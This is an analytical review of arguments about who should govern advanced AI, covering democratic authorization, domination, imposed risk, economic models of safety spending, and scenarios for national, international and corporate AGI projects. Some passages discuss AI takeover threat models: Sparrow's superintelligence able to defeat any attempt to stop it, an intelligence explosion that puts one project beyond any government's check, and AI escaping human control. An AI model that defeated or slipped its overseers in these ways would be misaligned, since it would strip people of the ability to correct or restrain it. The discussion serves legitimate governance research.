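Lazar gives the example of contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. Phone apps could warn people who had been near an infected person, but to work properly they needed software from Google and Apple. The two companies chose a design that kept no central record of who had met whom. This protected privacy but meant the apps could not support the manual tracing that health workers were doing. Lazar argues that even if the companies struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

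AI companies make decisions of this kind whenever they train a model to refuse something. They usually describe this as controlling the model, but Lazar argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) that it also governs the users. A person can break a law and defend the choice in court, but when a model won't answer, the user has no act to defend. A company can also change what its model refuses for everyone at once. Few people object when a model refuses to provide a bomb recipe, but a company could train it just as effectively to refuse to help organize a strike.

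Lazar holds that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from them. By this standard, public authorization matters very little for an app that writes birthday poems but a great deal for transformative AI.

### Kind masters

The republican philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being dominated, even by a kind master. In his view, a law can interfere with citizens without dominating them if they can contest it and force the government to take account of their interests.

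In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this to superintelligent AI. He drew on the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we were lucky, computers in control might keep us as pets. Many researchers hope to make such an AI friendly, but Sparrow argues that people would still be its pets, however kindly it treated them. Even if the AI consulted people before acting, it could ignore them, and by assumption it would be clever enough to defeat any attempt to stop it. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider researching AI at all.

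Sparrow's argument is about the AI, not the company that makes it. No chief executive can defeat every human attempt at restraint, because executives need staff to work for them and a power company to supply them, and the police can arrest them. A state that can still overrule a company can therefore prevent it from dominating people. The argument applies fully to the company only if the AI obeys its makers and becomes strong enough to defeat the state, since the makers would then have the power that Sparrow fears the AI would have.

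In one respect, the argument works better against people than against AI. Sparrow concedes that an AI that could be relied on never to want to harm anyone strains our intuitions about domination. No founder can be relied on in that way, because founders may change their minds, sell their companies or die.

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, apply the idea of domination to today's developers. If a company invites the public to help design a system but can drop or ignore them whenever it likes, the participants depend on its goodwill, much as the subjects of a benevolent dictator do. They admit that the comparison may look extreme. They propose that the law require an independent person in the design process to check that developers take the public's views into account. Developers would also have to disclose what they did with those views, and participants could contest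 it.

Lazar rejects Pettit's standard, arguing that nobody can remove the very possibility of interference and that trying to would be undesirable. Lazar instead judges freedom by how likely wrongful interference is. Suppose one company has a 1% chance of abusing its power and another has a 30% chance, and nobody can overrule either. On Sparrow's view both companies dominate their users, but on Lazar's the second company's users are much less free. Lazar's measure seems more useful for comparing two bad arrangements. However, nobody knows the real probabilities, and a company's promises are poor evidence of them. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because an enforceable power to overrule the company would reduce both the risk of abuse and the domination.

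### The case for private control

Investors paid for the computers, and the company's staff built the models. A view like Robert Nozick's implies that the owners may therefore do what they like with both, as long as they respect other people's rights. This is a good argument against a government taking the models only because it wants them for itself. But owning something does not include a right to harm other people. The owner of a dam, for example, may not flood the valley below. Even John Stuart Mill, who wanted to limit the state's power over individuals, thought it could restrict people's liberty to prevent harm to others.

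Customers also have a kind of control. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) compares consumers, who validate companies through their purchases, with voters who elect governments. Unlike a dictator's subjects, customers can leave, and a company that refuses too many reasonable requests will lose business to one that doesn't. This is enough control for most products, but it fails when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, or when the few companies at the frontier all adopt the same rule. Competition can also favor the least careful company.

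An essay from Publix, a journalism center in Berlin, describes a common belief that only the big companies have the knowledge, money and speed to beat undemocratic rivals in an AI race. The companies' engineers may be the only ones who can do this, but it doesn't follow that their employers should choose the goals, since governments can hire engineers or contract with the companies, as they do for weapons.

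In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) studied how two chief executives, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, claim this kind of authority in essays from autumn 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei criticizes AI leaders who act like prophets but also predicts that the human lifespan will double. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman writes that "deep learning worked", a phrase that leaves out the decisions to fund it. Both essays mention risks before moving on to the benefits, and neither discusses revenue or competitors. Barkett argues that the essays make the companies look indispensable without claiming that they are.

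Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett grants that imitation and market pressure may partly explain the resemblance. He also grants that the study can't establish whether readers were persuaded. A prediction made in a self-serving style can still be true. But the study does show how easily a reader can move from "this technology is coming" to "these people should run it", and the second claim needs its own argument.

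Fear of the state is probably the best reason to keep AI in private hands, since a government can imprison people, while a company can only close someone's account. Governments have always needed soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order, and obedient AI could replace both. Elections don't remove the danger. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns of a kind of democracy that identifies the majority's values and then pushes minorities to conform to them. These are strong reasons to divide power rather than give one ministry all advanced AI, but they also apply to a company that nobody can overrule. A government might also commandeer a private company's models, in which case private ownership would have protected no one.

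### Against "democratizing AI"

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) objects to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand has weak grounds and that meeting it would duplicate existing institutions. He adds that participation takes time and money, which leads to injustices of its own, and that the public can overlook moral problems. He also thinks participation is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand. He would rather democratize the agencies and officials that already govern than add new meetings.

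The important objection is that the grounds for public participation are weak. As Maas and Moreno Inglés explain it, participation takes a lot of resources and so needs a justification, which it might have where a power coerces people, has pervasive effects or draws them into a system of cooperation. Himmelreich denies that AI does any of these, arguing that a court that uses software to set bail was already coercing people and that the pervasive effects come from society's underlying structures.

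Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts all use it, and that this is a form of coercion. They also deny that anyone can separate a technology's effects from those of the society around it. Their notion of coercion seems too broad. People can't opt out of electricity either, and the usual response is to set up a regulator, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends. Himmelreich's paper came out in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and Maas and Moreno Inglés have the better case on pervasive effects, at least for transformative AI, which has such effects by definition.

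Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue for participation even where it doesn't improve decisions, because listening to people is part of treating them as equals. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Perhaps people value having a say, or perhaps, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, they tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm had done well. Either way, the experiment measured whether people felt fairly treated, and a skillful company could produce that feeling without giving up any power.

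Other replies are more cautious. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) accepts that democratizing AI may have drawbacks but rejects eight common arguments against it as misconceived. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that companies would lose less from using democratic processes for some decisions than from regulation, a forced breakup or a loss of public trust. This is not obviously true, since companies are not already handing over such decisions.

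Himmelreich's objections do little to weaken Lazar and Pascal's argument, because a parliament can have the power to halt a training run without millions of people helping to design the system.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its models on a written "constitution". In the basic method, one copy of a model writes pairs of answers, another copy judges which answer better fits the constitution's principles, and training pushes the model towards the preferred answers. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, welcomes the openness of this method but argues that a public list of principles doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Abiri also finds a political community missing, because a private company wrote the principles for everyone.

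Abiri proposes that citizens draft the document through public hearings, online consultations and citizens' assemblies. The law would then require companies to train every frontier model in the country on it, or give them strong incentives to do so. Because the drafters would share a history and a legal system, Abiri expects the document to have an authority that a company's list can't. Abiri calls this a thought experiment, which assumes that the training method works.

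By 2026 Anthropic's constitution had become a much more serious document. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, credits the company for that and for its openness, but argues that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". This seems right, because a constitution that a king hands down is still the king's, however well it is written.

A public constitution would leave some important questions open. Lazar points out that Claude's first constitution contained conflicting principles and did not rank them, which left much of the interpretation to the model. A constitution drafted by a large assembly would hardly be more consistent. It would also cover only how the model should behave, and not who owns it, who may copy it or whether to build a stronger one.

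### Risks that nobody agreed to

Someone who never uses AI may still die in an accident or an attack that AI makes possible. According to Lazar, exposing people to such risks is itself a way of having power over them. Ordinary activities such as driving also put people at risk without their consent, but the risk to pedestrians is small, most pedestrians also benefit from cars, and voters can lower the speed limit. With AI, a few developers impose the risk on everyone, and a catastrophe might be impossible to reverse.

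Whether developers could pay people to accept the risk depends on how large it is. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of death is $10 per person. Paying 8 billion people would cost $80 billion, which investors might conceivably raise. A one-in-a-thousand risk would require $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion, which they could not raise. Nobody knows which risk figure is closer to the truth. The $10 million value also reflects how people trade money against small, separate risks, so it is a poor guide to a risk of everyone dying together, when nobody would be left to spend the compensation.

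Paying people a fair price for bearing a risk is not the same as getting their consent. If someone takes your car and leaves a generous rental fee, they have still taken it without your permission. Payment would be fine if people could refuse both the money and the risk, as volunteers in a drug trial can, but a developer can't limit a global risk to volunteers. The law does allow some forced sales, as when a state buys a house to make way for a railway. In those cases, however, a public body makes the decision, the owner can challenge it in court, and the owner is still alive to use the money.

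A vote justifies imposing a risk better than a payment does, because it lets the people at risk take part in the decision. Voters elect governments that license nuclear power stations, and residents who voted against those governments have to live with the result. That seems acceptable when the risk is modest and a later parliament can end it, but much less acceptable when the gamble is irreversible. Even after a fair election, a majority that wanted to get rich could not rightly stake the minority's lives on a coin toss.

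A national vote also leaves out most of the people at risk, since Americans cannot consent for Kenyans any more than OpenAI's board can consent for Americans. Taking risks on that scale would require at least an agreement among countries, and even then it might be wrong to take them merely for gain.

Developers reply that somebody else will build the technology less carefully, so going ahead lowers the total risk. If so, building it is more like a vaccination program, which harms a few people but makes everyone safer on average, and consent matters less. This argument depends on whether going ahead lowers the total risk, and a developer with billions at stake is a bad judge of that.

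### Whether paying creates a right to control

Paying for something does not in itself give people the right to run it, though taxpayers who fund AI may feel that it does. People who buy bread don't acquire the bakery, and a small grant to a battery company doesn't entitle the public to choose its next product. People can also have a claim to control AI without having paid for it, since the objection to unaccountable power does not depend on who paid.

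The principle that control should follow payment would also give control to the wrong people. Someone who paid a hundred times as much tax would deserve a hundred times as much influence, and a Kenyan who paid nothing but bore the risk would deserve none. Shareholders' meetings work this way, but in a democracy people have a say because the decisions govern them.

Public money weakens the company's argument from property, because the company can no longer say that it took all the financial risk itself. It also entitles the public to know how the company spent the money, and lets the government set conditions before it pays. Taxpayers have a grievance that investors lack, because they had no choice about paying and usually received nothing in return, not even the vote in the company that investors usually get.

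Jacobin (2026) reports that the economist Cecilia Rikap, discussing proposals to nationalize American AI companies, argues that ownership does not equal control. For example, a treasury that held half of a company's shares without voting rights would collect half of any dividends but could not vote on the company's decisions.

Some people would be content with a share of the money and no control over the technology. An essay in New Global Politics considers the view that sharing AI's benefits widely would make it democratic enough, but argues that democracy is at its core a fair and equal way of deciding together. Suppose an AI company pays every citizen $5,000 a year. That could repay people for the tax and compensate some of those who lose their jobs, which would meet several of the objections to making them pay. But if the company can stop the payments when it likes, they add to its power,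 because people who live on the money will be afraid to oppose it.

A dividend guaranteed by law is better because the company can't take it away. That income gives people some freedom to turn down a bad job or criticize the company, but they still couldn't stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. Democracies don't let citizens sell their votes, even at a good price, partly because each vote also helps protect people who didn't sell theirs.

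## Economic models of how much public money AI warrants

Economists have tried to estimate how large the tax should be, and have mostly not addressed who should control the AI. Their models use specific probabilities and prices in the expected-value argument, and most of them are about safety.

### A 1% risk at $10 million a life

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a statistical life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger is up to twenty years away, people can spread the payments over that time at $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5% of GDP.

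Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was higher, at 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. Jones treats the comparison cautiously, since the pandemic was short and nobody had established that 4% was the right amount to give up. The two cases also differ because people could lower their own risk from Covid-19 by staying at home, and many did so without being told. Individuals cannot protect themselves in this way from a catastrophe that kills everyone, which is why AI safety needs collective funding.

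Jones then builds a model in which one typical person splits their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period of some years, the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in the shops. With some rearranging, this gives a simple rule:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

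Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is cautious. The value of life, $10 million, is about 180 times yearly consumption of $56,000. With a 1% risk, the rule gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

The full model needs more assumptions.

| Assumption | Main value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
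| Share of that risk that unlimited money could remove | Half | None to all |
| Share of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove | Half | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

With the main values, Jones gets an optimal budget of 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Starting from half the risk gives 8.3%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one gives 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges in the table. The average budget was 8.1% of GDP, and at least 1% was justified in 65% of the runs. In 33% of them the best budget was zero, because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. (The 65% is a share of the combinations that Jones chose to try, so it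 isn't the probability that spending 1% of GDP is right.)

The larger figures are hard to reconcile with Jones's own assumptions. Under his main values, half of a 1% risk can be removed, and spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, removes half of that. This reduction of a quarter of a percentage point is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life, too little to justify the spending. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating what people give up. Counting the cost of all ten years lowers the simple rule's result from 1.8% to about 0.18% of GDP, or roughly $50 billion a year. Under the main values in the table, the best budget becomes zero.

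This still leaves room for a smaller program. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to American business lobbyists and public affairs staff, Jones (2025) called $100 billion a year "easy to justify". Over ten years that would cost each American about $3,000, so it pays for itself if it lowers their chance of dying by 0.03 percentage points, a thirtieth of a 1% risk. If the effectiveness figure in the table is right, the program would achieve less than half the reduction needed. But that figure is a guess about what would happen if a country spent its entire income on a field that is now tiny, and the first few projects could easily do far more good per dollar than the average. The case for $100 billion a year depends almost entirely on effectiveness, which nobody has measured.

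### How much risk growth is worth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models whether to use advanced AI at all and, if so, for how long. In one scenario, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up".

They should stop when life has become too valuable to risk for more consumption. A year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption to an average American today, and the multiple rises as people get richer. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the risk stops being worth taking when the multiple reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model means how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

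| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so very large gains in consumption justify taking a very large risk. At 2 or above, wellbeing has an upper limit, even with infinite consumption. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the answer in all three rows is never to start.

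Longer lives change the answer again, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra goods do. In the 2025 talk, Jones reported that people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI also halved death rates. On this view, only the total risk of dying matters, whether from cancer or AI, so extinction is no worse than 8 billion separate deaths. Anyone who thinks it is worse than that should accept a much lower risk.

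*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) asks a similar question about a benevolent planner who acts for all of humanity. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) In the paper's main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and risk aversion is 1.5. The planner should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. That limit rises to 45% if risk aversion is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if it is 2. Growiec and Prettner consider all three levels of risk aversion reasonable, so the tolerable risk varies by a factor of about 40,000 depending on a number that economists have not settled.

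They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make the AI safe. Even with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. An economy growing at 30% a year multiplies eightfold in about seven years, so the sacrifice delays reaching any given level of consumption by about seven years, though the first few years would be very hard. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption.

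These are prices for removing all the risk. A treasury can't use them to value a particular research program, because the model has no term for how much risk a program removes. Jones's spending model is more useful for this purpose, despite its faults.

Growiec and Prettner raise the question of who decides, which is rare in this literature. They expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide, and they suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks. By their figures, a chief executive with a risk aversion of 1 would go ahead at a 40% chance of extinction, while a public with a risk aversion of 1.5 would refuse at 1%.

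### An ordinary cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

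They propose a package of measures costing the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to pandemic defenses, and up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. They assume the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, but admit they lack the space to defend this assumption fully.

- A cut of 0.1 points in the global risk lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points, because a catastrophe might kill only five people in nine.
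- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years brings this down to $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

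Because AI gets so little of the money, we can learn almost nothing about AI from the total. Applied to the AI part alone, the same method shows that spending $10 billion on AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. This is much easier to believe than anything needed to justify spending several percent of GDP, and it is probably the best economic argument for a tax to fund AI safety.

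The package could pass on average even if some of its parts fail, so a government would have to test each part, and ideally each extra billion. The package is also worth most to a large, rich country. Britain, which has roughly a fifth of America's population and values a life at roughly a fifth as much, would get about a twenty-fifth of the benefit for the same money. Shulman and Thornley reply that countries could share the cost, but such agreements are hard to reach even when everyone would gain.

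### How far a democracy may go

Shulman and Thornley choose not to count the people who might live in the distant future, though doing so would make their numbers far larger. A government that acted on those larger numbers would have to raise taxes steeply and cut pensions and medical care in exchange for tiny reductions in risk. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it. Instead, they would have governments fund whatever passes the ordinary test, plus whatever citizens will pay for out of moral concern. For instance, if Americans were willing to give $5 a year each for future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization.

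This conflates two claims. A policy that voters would reject is impractical, but a government would not necessarily be wrong to try it. People admire some politicians precisely because they moved against slavery before most voters did. Nor is a safety rule undemocratic just because it costs a little more than it saves, since governments regularly pass such rules.

The moral objection is much stronger when the burden is heavy. A government that halved everyone's income to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million would be doing something wrong, even if it stayed in office. The objection therefore limits how large the tax can be, and a program costing each taxpayer even a few hundred dollars a year is far below that limit.

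### Safety money and capability money

None of these results supports a subsidy for making AI more capable. In Jones's spending model, AI arrives whatever the government does, and public money only makes it less dangerous. Growiec and Prettner's large sums are for avoiding a catastrophe. Jones's earlier model counts the growth that AI brings, but it concerns whether to use the technology. Private investors are also already paying to build it.

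Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, when companies were spending billions on capabilities. The figure is old, but the reason for the gap remains. Jones points out that AI companies don't bear the risks they impose on everyone else. He asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, and spend the revenue on safety. Developers and their customers would bear the cost first, much as Nozick would have airlines pay for soundproofing.

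Safety research also needs computing power, which it may lack more than money. A company with a fixed stock of chips can give safety research more computing power only by taking it from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that is 18 months from building an AI that outperforms top human experts. The company puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers.

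Taking chips from customers immediately reduces their service. Taking them from capability research delays both better models and the point at which the research chips can serve customers. In Gan's main case, the chips should come from customers if customers will get more than 63.5% of the computing power once the AI is finished. Otherwise, some should also come from capability research. The answer also depends on how much computing power research already uses. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, Gan finds it better to take the chips from capability research.

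In the scenario, if customers give up 11.5% of their services during the 18 months and the company does the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in another version. Gan says these numbers come from judgments about risk and are not estimates. It is more useful for policy that a government could require such a split by law. The law would still force people to fund the safety work, but they would do so as customers and shareholders, and no money would pass through the treasury.

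### The case for subsidizing capabilities

The best economic case for subsidizing capabilities is that inventors keep only part of what their inventions are worth. Rivals copy them, customers get more than they pay for, and later inventors build on them. William Nordhaus, among others, had stressed this gap between private and social gains before Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the social return for the whole US economy. (This is Benjamin Jones, a different economist.)

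Jones and Summers imagine that the country does no research and development for one year. It saves the 2.7% of GDP that it usually spends on research, but it misses a year of productivity growth, so income is 1.8% lower in every later year than it would have been. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent loss is worth 36% of a year's GDP, or about thirteen times the saving. They put the return at over $10 for each dollar. They then lower this estimate because inventions take time to spread, often need new machinery, and aren't the only source of growth. They also raise it to account for better health and benefits to other countries. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, reports a return of about $5 per dollar for the United States after these adjustments.

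An AI that makes discoveries itself might have even larger spillovers. Suppose, as in Jones's talk, that AI will eventually halve the death rate. About 3 million Americans die each year, so a subsidy that brought this forward by one month would mean about 125,000 fewer deaths. If only the total number of deaths matters, the subsidy would be worthwhile unless it raised the risk of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. The real limit would be lower, because most of the people saved would be old. This gives supporters of faster AI a serious argument that doesn't depend on anyone getting richer.

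But a return of $5 is an average over all research, including basic science that no company would fund. The next dollar spent on frontier AI could return much less. It might pay for work that a rival is already doing, or help one company take another's customers. Jones and Summers themselves warn that policy should depend on the return to additional spending, which may differ from the average.

The subsidy may also replace private money, and the tax that funds it makes people work and invest a little less. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 cents of each subsidized dollar pays for research that investors would have funded anyway, and that collecting the dollar costs the economy another 30 cents. The subsidy then adds 20 cents of research, which brings $1 of benefits at a return of five to one. Society is 50 cents ahead once the 20 cents of research and the 30 cents lost through taxation are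 subtracted. But taxpayers lose $1.30 and get back at most $1, while investors keep the 80 cents they no longer have to spend. If the extra research returns only two to one, society as a whole loses too, by 10 cents.

The calculation should also include any added danger. If each life is valued at $10 million, raising the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point costs Americans about $340 billion. A subsidy for capabilities therefore makes most sense for fairly safe work that companies can't profit from, such as using existing models to look for drugs that have no patent protection. Training the next frontier model is the weakest candidate, because investors want to pay for it and it carries most of the risk.

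### What the totals leave out

All of these models rely on somebody's judgment for their figures on risk and effectiveness. Jones's main simulations use risks of up to 2% and another set goes up to 10%, the median AI researcher says 5% or 10%, and Gan starts from 75% in one case and 25% in another. A rough guess can be too low as easily as too high, so this uncertainty is no reason to spend nothing. But running 10 million simulations doesn't make a guess any better supported, and a government would learn more from funding some safety research and checking whether it works.

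The models also treat the public as a single taxpayer. A budget of 1% of GDP averages $850 a person. For someone who earns $20,000, an equal charge would take more than 4% of their income, while a proportional tax would take $200. Jones notes that poor people have more reason to gamble on growth than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A rich majority might therefore vote for caution at the expense of people who need the growth more. An average willingness to pay would hide this disagreement, along with the objections of people like Carrie Weber in Effingham, who did not want the technology at any price.

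Jones's models count who is alive and how much they consume. If a safety program removed the whole risk of extinction by making AI perfectly obedient to the head of one company, it would be a complete success in these models, even if nobody could ever overrule that person again.

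## Scenario analyses of public and private AI projects

Writers who ask who would control advanced AI mostly use scenario analysis. They suppose that somebody builds AI far more capable than today's under a particular arrangement, such as a government laboratory or a company that anyone can invest in, and reason step by step about who would end up with power. These scenarios involve no measurement, so they give little evidence of how likely their outcomes are. If a scenario has five steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is only about one in three. Scenario analysis is useful mainly because it makes writers state their assumptions, so a reader who rejects the conclusion can look for the assumption they think is wrong.

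Much of this work comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Some of its writers use a more demanding standard for AGI than Lazar and Pascal, who compare AI with the median human. The philosopher William MacAskill's *An international project to develop AGI*, for example, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

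### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | Who can remove the deciders | Who gains | If the deciders stop obeying the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several private companies | Investors and customers, with some public subsidy | Each company's management | Its board and shareholders | Owners and customers, and the public through taxes | Rivals can expose the company, and the state can take it over |
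| One national government project | That country's taxpayers | Officials under the head of government | Voters and the legislature | Mainly that country's citizens | Courts, legislators and the project's own staff have to stop it |
| International body | Mainly taxpayers in the member countries | Representatives of the member governments | Each government, for its own representative only | Members, and outsiders if the treaty says so | Other members can withhold chips or shut down computers |
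| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | A company's management, under the host government's rules | Shareholders, in proportion to their votes | Shareholders, and the countries that tax the profits | The host government can halt the work, and investors can sue |
| Secret project | Taxpayers or investors who may not know | A small group | Only people who know about it | Whomever the group chooses | Perhaps nobody finds out in time |

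Real projects can combine features of more than one row. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the United States is already moving towards a mixture, in which the companies stay private but the government gains more say over who may use a model and when it is released. Kalash (2026) likewise thinks nationalization often begins with equity stakes, subsidies and vetoes, and rarely with a seizure. Taxpayers could therefore fund something close to a national project without any legislature having voted to create it.

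Scenario writers rarely ask whether a tax to fund AI is justified, but the answer depends partly on the arrangement between the government and the companies. Public money for a successful private company may mostly replace what investors would have spent. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) considers what happens if both companies fail in the markets and the government turns them into national laboratories under democratic control. Public money would not displace private investment in that case, but taxpayers should ask why the investors left.

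### Rule by a chief executive

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the case in which control of an AI project matters most. The governing board of the first AGI project would probably keep the final say over the rules its AI follows, including the power to change them. The AI might then speed up AI research so much that each improvement quickly leads to the next, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. If the explosion were large enough, the project could pull so far ahead that no government could check it. The people who ran it would in effect govern the world and decide whether to give up any of that power.

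If the project belongs to a company, the AI will obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. Forethought thinks the first case probably leads to one-person rule and the second carries a major risk of it, because a chief executive with such an AI could ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would hold power. Democratic governments have at least some experience restraining political power, and a better claim to hold it than companies do.

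This comparison is skewed because it pairs a badly behaved chief executive with fairly well-behaved officials. An official with an AI that nobody could check would have the same reason to ignore parliament as a chief executive has to ignore the board. Democracies have learned to restrain leaders who depend on millions of other people, but they have never had to restrain one who doesn't. A government also has a better claim than a company to control such an AI only on behalf of its own citizens.

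Forethought points out that a company is less likely than a government to become a world government, because the company's own state starts out far stronger and can take it over. A company may therefore face a better outside check, even if its internal rules are worse. Which matters more depends on whether the state would notice in time. Forethought expects the state to step in eventually and set up a public project in haste, which is a reason to plan one earlier. Its claims are only about what becomes more attractive if people take this scenario seriously, not about which arrangement is best overall.

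### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively argue against a single project in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They compare how a single project and several competing ones would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single project would end the race among Western companies, which might otherwise skimp on safety to stay ahead. But regulation could also slow that race, and competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to slow down when development becomes dangerous, or it might prompt China to pool its own chips. The effect on security is also unclear, since a single project would have fewer places to defend but would be a more tempting target.

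Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, and it would work more closely with the White House than several companies could, partly because the president has limited time. Rules could require the project to share access and submit to checks, but they had seen no plan that would clearly still constrain it once it became very powerful. Their judgment also depends on their estimate that the risk from AI escaping human control is below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% should care much more about racing and might reasonably prefer one project.

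Some people think this debate is pointless because rising costs will leave only one project anyway. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can both make a profit. Suppose building it costs $100 billion. In a $250 billion market, two equal competitors would each earn $125 billion and make a profit, but in a $150 billion market, each would earn $75 billion and lose money.

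The two Forethought analyses disagree less than they seem to. If the leader can pull far ahead of everyone else, having several companies only leaves open which one will do so. Companies can keep one another in check if the others stay close behind the leader. Hadshar and Davidson think the law could keep them close, for instance by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. That is plausible if progress takes years, but much less so if the decisive lead opens up in weeks, before a regulator can act.

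### Sharing the project among countries

To counter the temptation facing officials, Forethought mainly proposes bringing in other governments, each of which would fear domination by the rest. People often propose a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that governments run jointly. MacAskill prefers a body modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite network and gave members votes in line with their stakes.

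In his plan, the members fund the project, which hires one or more companies to build AGI. They also ban the training of frontier models anywhere else without its approval. The votes break down as follows:

- the United States has 52%
- eight other founding members, chosen as close allies or for their part in making chips, share 15%
- all countries in good standing share 10%
- other countries can buy into the remaining 23% (companies can too, but without votes).

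Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States wins every ordinary vote. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to meet the first requirement. The United States can block a major decision on its own, and so can any four of its fellow founders, because six of the nine have to agree.

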